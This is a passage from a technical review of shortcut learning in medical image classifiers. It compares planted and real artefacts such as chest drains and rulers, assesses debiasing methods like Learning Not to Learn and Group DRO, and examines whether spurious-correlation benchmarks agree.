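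The methods differ most clearly on the inverted sets, but these sets completely reverse the training correlation, which makes any reliance on the shortcut look worse than it would in most hospitals. MINE uses an extra network to estimate how much information the two parts of the representation share, and MMD measures the difference between two distributions. The ranges are standard deviations over five training runs.

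| Method | Digits, stroke thickness | X-rays, sex | Retina, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 |
| Rebalancing | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 |
| Adversarial training | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 |
| Adversarial training with rebalancing | 96 ± 1 | 72 ± 9 | 92 ± 4 |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 |
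| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 |
| MINE with rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 84 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 |
| MMD | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 |
| MMD with rebalancing | 97 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 | 93 ± 4 |

Adversarial training scored about the same as rebalancing on the digits and the retinal scans, where the features were artificial, but 20 points lower on the X-rays, where the attribute was real. Someone who tested it only on the two artificial features would have thought it a reasonable alternative to rebalancing.

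The three datasets differ in how hard the task is as well as in whether the artefact was planted, so difficulty could also explain why adversarial training worked on the planted features and failed on the real one. Even the best methods reached only 88 for effusion on the original test set, compared with 99 for digits and drusen. When the disease is hard to see, the network is more likely to rely on a shortcut, and removing the shortcut leaves it with less useful information. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to plant the filter in the same X-rays, keep effusion as the label and set the same alignment. If adversarial training failed there too, the difficulty of effusion would be the more likely cause.

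One weakness of adversarial training affects all three datasets equally. As with chest drains, the spurious feature can be predicted from the label, here with 95% accuracy, so the network can't remove all information about the feature without losing some about the label. Distance correlation has the same conflict. Its penalty rises when images that are far apart in one part of the representation also tend to be far apart in the other. As long as disease and sex are correlated in the training data, two accurate parts will show this pattern.

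Rebalancing removes the conflict by making the two labels independent, which probably explains why it raised the score for distance correlation on the X-rays from 49 to 85. It raised the score for adversarial training only to 72, so that method must have had other difficulties. MINE reached 85 without rebalancing, which the argument doesn't explain, but it took much longer to train, needing 501 minutes on the digits compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

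A more basic problem is that Müller and Berens used MMD to make the two parts of the representation independent, but MMD only measures how much their distributions differ. If both parts were exact copies of each other, their MMD would be about zero, yet each would completely determine the other. This may be why stroke thickness could still be predicted with 98% accuracy from the part meant for the digit, even with rebalancing. Müller and Berens suggest a different explanation, that MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

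A spurious feature can also remain in the representation without doing much harm. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict stroke thickness from the part of the representation meant for the digit with 84% accuracy, compared with 80% for ERM. Yet the inverted AUROC rose from 88 to 97. The final layer had evidently learned not to rely on thickness, much as retraining the last layer stops a network from using the background in Waterbirds.

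### How the result depends on correlation strength

Müller and Berens repeated the comparison at several training alignments up to 98%, always testing on the inverted sets. On the digits, no method substantially outperformed ERM at alignments up to 85%. At 95%, most gained 5 to 10 points over ERM, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30.

The retinal scans followed a similar pattern, but the gains began at around 90% to 93% alignment and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. Adversarial training was competitive at 95% but not at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already improved on ERM between 70% and 85% alignment. Adversarial training without rebalancing performed worse above 90%, while the version with rebalancing remained stable.

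A comparison at 95% therefore includes three different stages. The digits are near the point where mitigation starts to matter, while the X-rays are well past it. At 80%, a digit experiment would suggest that mitigation is unnecessary, but an X-ray experiment would show that it is needed. Since many natural correlations are much weaker than 95%, a planted test on an easy task could underestimate the benefit of mitigation as well as overestimate it.

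Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% by pointing to a COVID-19 collection, much like the one that Murali and colleagues recreated, in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source. This is good evidence that strong correlations occur when researchers combine datasets. But it doesn't make 95% realistic for sex and pleural effusion, because there is no comparable way for that correlation to arise.

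### Superimposed and real rulers

The studies above planted a feature in the training data to create a shortcut. Researchers can also plant a feature only in the test data, to find out whether an existing network already has a shortcut. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did this in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, using a commercial melanoma network trained on more than 150,000 images. They took images of 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, and digitally added the scale bars of six manufacturers, giving seven versions of each image, including the original.

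Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0%, a specificity of 87.9% and an AUROC of 0.953. None of the scale bars changed the sensitivity significantly, but four reduced the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. A specificity of 0% means the network classified every harmless mole as a melanoma.

Only two of the scale bars significantly reduced AUROC. A scale bar can reduce specificity with little effect on AUROC because specificity depends on a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC depends on how the network ranks the lesions. If a scale bar raises every lesion's score by a similar amount, many moles cross the threshold but the ranking hardly changes. The remaining two scale bars had no significant effect on specificity, so no single answer holds even for superimposed rulers.

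These rulers were digital, so the result applies to real photographs only if the network responds to real rulers in the same way. According to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, Winkler and colleagues found that results with superimposed rulers were not significantly different from those with rulers photographed on the skin. This is the most direct evidence here that a planted medical artefact can replace a real one, but it is limited because a real difference may not be statistically significant, especially in a small sample.

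The check also concerns only appearance. A digital ruler has to look enough like a real one to trigger whatever the network learned from its training images. It doesn't have to reproduce the reasons dermatologists used rulers in those images, because the training data already contains the effects of those reasons. A ruler planted in the training data would have to resemble a real one and reproduce those reasons.

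Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei relied on the check when they could not obtain the images from the ruler study. They added rulers to the 130 lesions from the earlier study of ink marks, which gave them test images with real ink and digital rulers on the same lesions. They trained the networks on real ink and rulers, with correlations they had amplified, and averaged AUROC over six runs:

| Method | Real ink | Superimposed rulers |
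|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Combination of the two | 0.949 | 0.958 |

All three mitigation methods use adversarial training. Learning Not to Learn comes from Kim and colleagues, and Turning a Blind Eye pushes the extra classifier's predictions towards equal probabilities for every answer. All the networks scored at least 0.99 on the same lesions without ink or rulers.

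Learning Not to Learn had the highest score of the three on ink and the lowest on rulers. This suggests that a method's success on one artefact is weak evidence for its success on another, even on the same lesions. It doesn't show that the method handles real marks better, because ink and rulers look different and the two training sets had different amounts of duplication.

### Do real drains leave the same traces as planted squares?

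Another way to compare planted and real artefacts is to look inside the network. Boland and colleagues measured a probe's confidence as the distance between its predicted probability and 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty. They compared networks trained on X-rays with a planted artefact at 100% alignment with a network trained on the same X-rays without it. Noise made the probes much more confident in the earliest layers. Squares had this effect mainly in the later layers, presumably because a network needs more processing to recognise a shape than a texture.

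This pattern would be useful if it also held for real artefacts, because it could reveal a shortcut without anyone labelling it. In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues tested this on MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text. They kept its image network fixed and trained 17 probes on natural data. They expected drains to appear late, like squares, and differences between scanners to appear early, like noise.

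The results for drains partly agreed. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with pneumothorax. But it rose whether or not the patient had a drain, so the increase could simply mark the point at which the network detects pneumothorax. Among images without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain, but it stayed below 0.25.

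That difference is hard to interpret because the confidence measure doesn't distinguish positive from negative predictions. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both give a confidence of 0.3. The probes may have wrongly predicted pneumothorax in patients with drains, as a shortcut would imply, or they may have predicted with more confidence that those patients were healthy. The drain labels for these images were also unreliable.

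To study scanners, Pedersen and colleagues looked at two diseases in PadChest. For one of them, an enlarged heart, confidence rose at several points in the network but was similar for both makes of scanner. This doesn't contradict Boland and colleagues, because the make of scanner barely predicts an enlarged heart there and would make a poor shortcut.

Scanner and pneumothorax are correlated in PadChest, and confidence rose early there, at the third block, as it had with planted noise. However, it rose for both makes of scanner. One of them had only four test images with pneumothorax, and its images also contain a letter "R" in the corner, which is closer to a planted square than to noise. Pedersen and colleagues say it isn't possible to tell from the curves which kind of shortcut the network uses.

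The evidence is too weak to support Pedersen and colleagues' conclusion that planted shortcuts behave similarly to real ones. Unlike Boland and colleagues, who could compare each network with one trained without the artefact, they had no version of MedCLIP trained without drains or scanner differences. They therefore can't tell how much of a rise in confidence comes from the artefact and how much from the disease. Their results fit the pattern from the planted tests, but they would also fit a network that processes drains quite differently.

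### What a planted mark cannot copy

Even a perfect copy of a drain or ruler differs from a real one in why it appears in the image. Researchers usually choose at random which images within each class get a planted mark, so diseased patients with and without it are otherwise alike. Diseased patients with and without a real drain may differ in other ways, because doctors don't decide at random who gets one.

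An invented example shows how this affects a test. Suppose that half of all pneumothoraces are large and half are small, and that a network ignores drains completely. It detects 90% of the large ones and 60% of the small ones. In both columns below, 75% of the patients have the mark or drain, but doctors prefer to treat large collapses:

| | Mark planted at random | Drain inserted by doctors |
|---|---|---|
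| Large pneumothoraces that have it | 75% | 95% |
| Small pneumothoraces that have it | 75% | 55% |
| Sensitivity for patients who have it | 75% | 79% |
| Sensitivity for patients who don't | 75% | 63% |

With real drains, the network has a sensitivity gap of 16 points even though it uses no shortcut. The same gap on the planted data would be good evidence of a shortcut, unless the mark had damaged the image. The example exaggerates a tendency for larger collapses to be drained more often. That tendency may not exist, since drains were slightly less common with the largest collapses in the X-rays from Li, Dapamede and colleagues. But the same calculation applies to any characteristic that affects both treatment and how easy the disease is to see.

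Rebalancing to mitigate the bias also has different effects for planted marks and real drains. Giving equal weight to patients with and without the planted mark still leaves half of the pneumothoraces small. Giving equal weight to patients with and without a real drain raises the share of small ones from 50% to 63%, because untreated cases count for more and 90% of them are small. The network then learns from a different mix of patients as well as a weaker correlation. This could help it detect small pneumothoraces, but a test with a planted mark would not show the change.

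Researchers could plant an artefact more realistically by adding it more often to images of severe cases. They would need a record of severity, and they still couldn't reproduce influences that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression of the patient.

A real drain also differs from a planted one because it lets the collapsed lung expand again. Drawing a drain on an untreated patient's X-ray leaves the collapse as it was, and erasing one from a treated patient's X-ray doesn't restore the collapse. These edits can therefore show how a visible tube affects a network's output, but they don't produce the image that the same patient would have had before or after treatment.

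Real artefacts also come with other cues. A patient X-rayed on a portable machine is often sicker, lies in a different position and has more equipment attached. Boland and colleagues planted two artefacts together, each tied to a different class, and their method still worked well. In a hospital, however, several cues may all be correlated with the same diagnosis. Müller and Berens note that a network can then switch to another shortcut when a method removes the first. Removing a real scanner's noise pattern may still leave the network able to use the patients' ages, their positions and the equipment around them, whereas the retinal filter was the only planted difference between the two groups of scans.

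## Do debiasing methods still work when the artefact is real?

The debiasing method Learning Not to Learn worked very well on coloured digits, but much less well on photographs of skin lesions with real rulers, ink and hair. Later work on the same photographs did better, but mainly for artefacts that someone had already identified and labelled.

### How Learning Not to Learn works

Kim and colleagues built the method from three connected networks. A feature extractor f turns an image x into a list of numbers, f(x). One classifier predicts the label from these numbers, and a second predicts the spurious feature b(x), such as the colour of a digit. Training minimises:

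> classification loss + λ · I(b(x); f(x))

The term I is the mutual information between the spurious feature, colour, and the extracted numbers. It measures how much the numbers reduce uncertainty about the colour, and is zero if they don't reduce it at all. λ sets the weight of I relative to accuracy.

Nobody can compute this term exactly, because it depends on the true probability of each colour given the numbers, so the second classifier estimates it. This classifier learns to recognise the colour, and its gradient passes back to the feature extractor. In ordinary training, the gradient would change the extractor to make the colour easier to recognise. Learning Not to Learn multiplies the gradient by a negative number, which makes the colour harder to recognise. Another term rewards the extractor when the second classifier is uncertain. If training succeeds, the second classifier performs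 badly because the numbers no longer contain information about the colour.

On ten-colour digits, the method beat ERM and Turning a Blind Eye at every strength of bias, and roughly matched a network that saw only greyscale images. Kim and colleagues also tested it on photographs with real features. They amplified the correlations to 100% by choosing which images to keep, for example only bright dogs and dark cats. The table gives accuracy on images with the opposite correlation and on a general test set, with Learning Not to Learn abbreviated to LNTL:

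| Training images | Label | Opposite: ERM | Opposite: LNTL | General: ERM | General: LNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs, dark cats | Species | 75.0% | 90.3% | 92.5% | 96.4% |
| Dark dogs, bright cats | Species | 66.5% | 87.3% | 85.2% | 93.8% |
| Young women, older men | Gender | 59.9% | 68.0% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Older women, young men | Gender | 57.8% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 74.5% |
| Young women, older men | Age | 54.3% | 65.3% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
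| Older women, young men | Age | 48.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 63.0% |

The brightness of an animal's coat is as real as a person's age, so the smaller gains on faces can't be due only to the feature being real. Kim and colleagues suggest that colour is independent of species, so unlearning it only helps, whereas age and gender are not fully independent and unlearning one can remove information about the other. Rulers in skin images are somewhere in between, because a ruler is a separate object but a dermatologist's decision to use one depends partly on the lesion.

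### Trap sets and the first test on skin lesions

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues applied Learning Not to Learn to the seven skin artefacts they had labelled. Using a shortcut can raise the score on an ordinary test set, so they built "trap sets", training and test splits chosen so that the artefacts correlate with malignancy in opposite directions. A network that relies on the artefacts does well in training but badly on the test.

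The researchers added a separate classifier for each of the seven artefacts and reversed the gradients of all the classifiers at once. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. The atlas images come from outside the training collection and include dermoscopic images, taken with a skin microscope, and ordinary clinical photographs.

| Network | Method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
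|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ERM | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-18 | ERM, background erased | 62.4 | 70.5 | – |
| ResNet-18 | LNTL | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |
| Inception-v4 | ERM | 52.6 | 78.5 | 63.4 |
| Inception-v4 | ERM, background erased | 55.8 | 72.4 | – |
| ResNet-152 | LNTL | 54.5 | 78.4 | 70.1 |

Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current debiasing methods were not ready for skin lesions. The ResNet-18 results, the only ones that compare Learning Not to Learn with ERM on the same network, are slightly more encouraging. Learning Not to Learn scored 7 points higher than ERM on the trap test, 4 points higher on the dermoscopic images and 2 points higher on the clinical ones. But its trap score of 51.4 is still close to chance. Bissoto and colleagues reported the largest improvement for the clinical images, which seems to refer to the rise from 63.4 to 70.1. Those two scores come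 from different networks, so the method may not account for the whole rise.

Erasing the background worked better than unlearning on the trap test, but not on the atlas. It can't remove hair, gel bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues tried a larger training set of 25,331 images, deeper artefact classifiers, and attaching those classifiers later in the network, but none helped.

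Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the study never tested the seven classifiers separately, so one of them could have harmed the whole network. Their own experiments, which dealt with ink and rulers one at a time, went much better. The 2020 result may therefore reflect the difficulty of unlearning seven artefacts together more than a weakness in the method. But real skin images often contain several artefacts, so a clinic would need a method that can handle them together.

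### A second attempt with adjustable traps

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) revisited the problem in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, using 12,360 training images and a trap whose strength they could adjust. The strength setting, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the trap procedure, rather than chance, assigns an image to a split. At 0, the splits are random and the correlations keep their natural strength.

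They measured these with the Spearman correlation, which for two yes-or-no variables runs from −1 (they always disagree) to 1 (they always agree). The values for six of the artefacts were:

| Artefact | Random split: training | Random split: test | Strongest trap: training | Strongest trap: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Rulers | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
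| Hair | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Ink | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

The correlation between gel borders and malignancy also reversed in the strongest trap, from 0.18 to −0.35. The trap reversed fewer correlations than its description suggests, since the correlation for gel bubbles hardly changed and patches were negatively correlated with malignancy in both splits.

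Even the strongest of these training correlations is weak compared with those in planted tests. The same measure gives 0.87 for the Waterbirds training set, while a correlation of 0.35 in a balanced dataset corresponds to an alignment of only about 68%. The true correlations may be somewhat stronger, because automatic detectors supplied the artefact labels and random labelling errors tend to weaken a measured correlation. Despite these weak correlations, ERM's AUROC was only 0.58 in the strongest trap, probably because several artefacts reversed at once.

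The 2022 study combined two debiasing methods, Group DRO and NoiseCrop. Group DRO used a group for each combination of diagnosis and artefacts. Seven artefacts and two diagnoses give 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups, of which just over 90 contained training images. NoiseCrop changes only the test images. It replaces everything outside the lesion with random coloured noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the picture.

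The study also tested Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which needs no artefact labels. At each training step, RSC switches off the features that contribute most to the prediction, so the network has to learn others. Results in the strongest trap were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.58 |
| RSC | 0.59 |
| Group DRO with artefact groups | 0.68 |
| ERM with NoiseCrop | just over 0.72 |
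| Group DRO with NoiseCrop | 0.74 |

The full pipeline gained 16 points over ERM, but NoiseCrop alone provided about 14 of them without changing the training. The ERM network had evidently learned useful lesion features despite the biased data, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found for birds. NoiseCrop lets the network use those features, but it requires an outline of every lesion.

When the training bias was low, Group DRO did worse than ERM. Bissoto and colleagues argue that this loss may be illusory, since artefacts still help on a test set with the same correlations as the training data. The loss could also be real, because Group DRO may learn less about the disease when it concentrates on groups with very few images. The results on the trap sets fit both explanations, so results on images from other sources matter more.

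### What happened on outside datasets

The 2022 study tested the networks on four outside datasets, two of which were the dermoscopic and clinical images from the atlas:

| Test set | Images | Artefacts shared with training | Result compared with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2, dermoscopic | 200 | Dark corners | Group DRO better at every training bias |
| PAD-UFES-20, clinical | 531 | Ink | Full pipeline better at every training bias |
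| Atlas, clinical | 839 | Few, with a different style of ruler | Group DRO better only after highly biased training |
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 872 | Few, with a different style of ruler | No gain |

Hair appeared in all four. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that debiasing helped most when the test images had artefacts similar to those in training. On this reading, the networks had learned to ignore the listed artefacts but not to prefer clinically meaningful features.

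This is plausible because Group DRO uses the groups in which rulers point to the wrong diagnosis to penalise a network that relies on rulers, but no group is defined by camera. If the network switches to subtle differences between cameras, the penalty may not change. A network that had come to rely on clinical features should have improved on all four datasets.

The evidence is limited, though. Bissoto and colleagues looked for an explanation after seeing the results, and four datasets aren't enough to test it. The gain on PAD-UFES-20 came from the pipeline with NoiseCrop, which erases the whole background, including any artefacts nobody has listed. The clearest support for the claim about what Group DRO taught the networks therefore comes from PH2, which has only 200 images.

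NoiseCrop lowered performance on the other three datasets. Bissoto and colleagues doubt that the noise itself caused the drop, since it had not caused problems on the ISIC test images. They think the networks were more likely using other spurious cues in the background, which would mean the scores for ERM and Group DRO were too optimistic. However, NoiseCrop also removes the skin around the lesion, which can contain real diagnostic information.

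### Known artefacts and real gains

Debiasing methods work better when researchers know the artefact, can label it, and the correlation is strong. The ink and ruler experiments by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, which used up to 20 copies of each marked melanoma, meet all three conditions. So does the X-ray experiment in which Müller and Berens found that rebalancing worked well.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025) divided large images into patches and found that the amount of tissue in a patch was strongly correlated with the tumour label, so the researchers did not have to amplify the correlation. They turned tissue size into a yes-or-no feature and applied a debiasing method based on gradient extrapolation. Worst-group accuracy improved over ERM at both size thresholds they tried. The gain matters most for tumour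 patches with little tissue, which surgeons find hard to assess.

Researchers can also plant artefacts to weaken a real correlation. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) labelled 2,000 skin images by hand and combined them with an earlier study's public labels, for a total of about 4,000 images. Black frames, their term for dark corners and similar borders, appeared in 26% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, while rulers appeared in 29% and 21%. During training, the researchers inserted frames or rulers into randomly chosen images of both classes, which made the artefact less informative about the diagnosis.

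To test the result, they inserted an artefact into every test image and counted how many predictions changed. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The table uses the insertion rate that left the fewest changed predictions for each network:

| Network | Artefact | Changed predictions: ordinary training | Changed predictions: with insertion | F1 on original images: ordinary training | F1 on original images: with insertion |
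|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Frame | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Frame | 6.7% | 2.5% | 86.6% | 83.2% |
| Vision Transformer | Frame | 66.6% | 1.2% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ruler | 1.9% | 1.0% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Ruler | 2.3% | 1.2% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Vision Transformer | Ruler | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 78.8% |

Debiasing had a very large effect on frames and did not reduce F1 in two of the three networks. Rulers caused few changes even before debiasing. The Vision Transformer became less sensitive to them, but its F1 fell by 10 points.

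Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues used different frames for training and testing, so the networks hadn't simply memorised particular frames. But all the frames were inserted artificially, so the test doesn't establish how much diagnosis improves for lesions photographed with a real frame. Also, after ordinary training, inserting a ruler mostly changed predictions from malignant to benign, although the hand labels recorded rulers more often in malignant images. Some of these changes may therefore come from the edit itself and not from a correlation the network had learned.

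### What happens at natural strength

Artefact correlations are often much weaker than in these tests. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also trained networks on the original ISIC data, without duplicating or removing images to create a bias. This time they tried to make the networks unlearn which instrument took each image, using image size as a proxy.

Five network designs and five test sets give 25 comparisons with ERM for each method. Learning Not to Learn had a higher AUROC than ERM in 10 of them, Turning a Blind Eye in 18, and a combination of the two in 16. Turning a Blind Eye raised AUROC from 0.768 to 0.857 on one set of clinical photographs with ResNeXt-101, but did worse than ERM on all five test sets with ResNet-101. Small differences may be noise, since the paper gives two sets of scores for what appears to be the same Learning Not to Learn setup, and they differ by up to 0.028.

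The same paper includes a network that unlearned rulers at their natural frequency. Compared with ERM on the same network design, its AUROC was between 0.001 and 0.008 lower on the three larger test sets. It was 0.033 and 0.138 higher on the two smaller ones, which have 100 images each, only 20 of them malignant. The benefit is much less certain than in the experiment with amplified rulers. (The paper's own comparison uses the ERM scores of a different network design, which makes the gains look larger on most of the test sets.)

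Research on fairness provides broader evidence about natural data. Fairness researchers test whether a network performs worse for some groups of patients, such as women or older people, and they use many of the same debiasing methods. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets. The mitigation algorithms did not make outcomes significantly fairer than ERM, either on data like the training set or on data from elsewhere. The rule for choosing which trained model to keep had a significant effect.

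This does not prove that the algorithms had no effect, and a gap between patient groups can have causes other than a shortcut. But the result is unlikely to depend on one badly chosen task, because it comes from ten datasets.

A method that closes a fairness gap at one hospital may fail at another if the correlation changes. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024) therefore examined fairness both on data like the training set and on external data. It tested whether networks use demographic information as a shortcut, mainly in six chest X-ray datasets but also in skin and eye images.

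*FairMedFM* (2024) extended this kind of benchmark to foundation models, covering 20 models, 17 datasets and six mitigation algorithms. It described work on measuring and reducing unfairness in these models as still at a very early stage.

### Training networks to locate the disease

Most of the methods above need someone to identify the artefact. An alternative is to label where the disease is, so that a network is less likely to use the rest of the image. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) compared yes-or-no labels with boxes around the disease and with exact outlines.

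Saab and colleagues explained the idea with simulated images of 40 × 40 pixels. Each diseased training image has an abnormal area of 8 × 8 pixels and a more visible spurious square of 12 × 12 pixels. A yes-or-no label in effect marks all 1,600 pixels as positive, including 144 from the spurious square and only 64 from the abnormality. An exact outline marks only the 64 abnormal pixels as positive, so the spurious square counts as negative. With the simulated pixel values, the variance among positive pixels falls from about 9.5 to 1. They argue that this helps the network learn a more consistent representation of the disease.

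They then tested this on pneumothorax, with chest drains as the spurious feature, and on melanoma, with several spurious features including surgical markings. Their "robust AUROC" is meant to measure performance when the spurious feature does not help:

| Label used for training | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.46 | Below 0.5 |
| Box | 0.72 | – |
| Exact outline | 0.82 | 0.73 |

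These are large gains on real artefacts, and the training labels mark the disease, not the drain. But the spurious correlation in the test set does not have the strength it would have in an ordinary hospital test set. A score below 0.5 suggests that the test includes many images in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer.

The theory also assumes that the artefact and the disease do not overlap. This is roughly true of a drain and a collapsed lung, but not of hair lying across a mole. It is not true at all of scanner noise, which is also present in the diseased area.

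Saab and colleagues cite an estimate that drawing an outline takes about 100 clicks, compared with one for a yes-or-no label. Methods that also learn from unlabelled images or from similarities between pixels raised robust AUROC by 5 points when few training images were available. *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, a follow-up by Hooper, Chen and colleagues, cites recent work that has greatly reduced the resources needed to train networks to outline disease.

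However, *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that methods designed to make networks focus only on abnormal regions did no better than ERM on medical images. The results may differ from those of Saab and colleagues because these methods add a penalty to ordinary classification, whereas Saab and colleagues changed the task to locating the disease.

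*Learning To Focus* (2026) takes the less demanding approach of having the network attend to the relevant part of the body, such as the lungs, and not necessarily to the disease itself. This could make a network less likely to use text in the corner of an X-ray, but it may not help with a chest drain, which often lies across the lung.

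## Do different benchmarks agree on which method is best?

A method can rank high on one benchmark and low on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, showed this using other researchers' published scores. Last-layer retraining (DFR) had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, animals and plants in different settings. They also examined which benchmarks are valid tests of mitigation and proposed a number, K, for finding the benchmark most similar to a new dataset.

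### The published scores

The scores come from SubpopBench, a library that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 networks to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. (Bell and colleagues count 22 methods, and the tables of scores list 19.) For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best one three times. These are some of the worst-group accuracies with group labels available:

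| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 23.7% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% | 42.7% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 41.9% |
| MMD | 83.9% | 24.4% | 40.7% |
| CRT | 79.7% | 87.2% | 43.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 37.6% |

LISA blends pairs of training images that share a label or a spurious feature but not both. CRT retrains the last layer on balanced data, much as DFR does.

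Bell and colleagues measured agreement with Pearson's r, which is 1 if the scores on two benchmarks rise together in a straight line and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. They describe the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA as mild and the one between Waterbirds and NICO++ as negative. The scores of the 19 methods in the tables give correlations of about 0.38 and −0.15.

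Each value depends heavily on one method. Without MMD, which did very badly on CelebA, the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA rises to 0.70. Without DFR, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ becomes +0.18. Comparing the ranks of all 19 methods instead of their accuracies also gives a slightly positive value, 0.16. None of the values for NICO++ differs significantly from zero, so the ranking on Waterbirds is almost no help in predicting the ranking on NICO++, but there is no clear sign that the order reverses. Someone who picked DFR for its accuracy on Waterbirds would still do badly on NICO++.

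Two benchmarks can also appear to disagree if all methods score nearly the same on one of them. Bell and colleagues rule this out because the standard deviation across methods is 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. However, the NICO++ figure falls to about 3 points without two very low scores. Several methods also scored exactly 40.0% on NICO++ in all three runs, presumably because the worst test group contains few images.

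### Why DFR did so badly on NICO++

NICO++ has 60 classes and six settings, such as grass, water and dim light, which gives 360 groups, some with no training images. Yang and colleagues classify the dataset as having unequal classes, unequal settings and missing groups, but not a spurious correlation. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation as well as unequal groups.

This difference matters because balancing the last layer helps with only some of these problems. Yang and colleagues averaged its effect on worst-group accuracy over the datasets in which each problem was dominant:

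| Main problem in the dataset | Change from ERM |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 points |
| Unequal classes | +11.9 points |
| Unequal feature values | 0.0 points |
| Groups missing from training | −0.4 points |

DFR's poor result also depends on the group labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld them, DFR scored highest on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. Without group labels, DFR balances the 60 NICO++ classes instead of the 360 groups, so it probably has more images in each category.

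Even with group labels, DFR's accuracy on NICO++ ranged from 0% to 40% depending on the network and its pretraining. Whether two benchmarks agree can therefore depend on the experimental setup.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. The simplest is that ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no failure to correct. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, which is 35.7 points on Colored MNIST and 12.7 on Waterbirds, but only 0.65 on ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in which the background is supposed to correlate with the object.

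A benchmark must also separate the methods, and ImageNetBG fails at this too. The standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies is only 2.2 points on ImageNetBG, compared with 22.9 on CheXpert. This may be partly because SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG. Methods that need group labels had to use class labels instead, so they couldn't correct for the background directly.

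Bell and colleagues give no cut-off for how much separation is enough. They reject ImageNetBG at 2.2 points but accept MetaShift, which contains photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, at just under 3. The amount of training data can also change how well a benchmark separates methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared methods on a version of Colored MNIST, and the gap between ERM and the best mitigation method shrank from 5.5 points with 500 training images to 1.5 with 2,000.

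The remaining requirement is convergent validity, a term from psychological testing. Benchmarks should agree more closely on rankings when they measure similar things. Testing this requires judging how similar two benchmarks are, which is the purpose of K.

### How K works

K compares two versions of the same network on the worst test group. One version uses ERM, and the other uses reweighting, so that each training image counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group:

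> K = log [P(correct labels | images, reweighted network) / P(correct labels | images, ERM network)]

In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, while each landbird on land gets 4,795/3,498, or about 1.4. This weighting makes the background much less useful to the network. If K is well above zero, discouraging the network from using the spurious feature during training improves its performance in the worst group.

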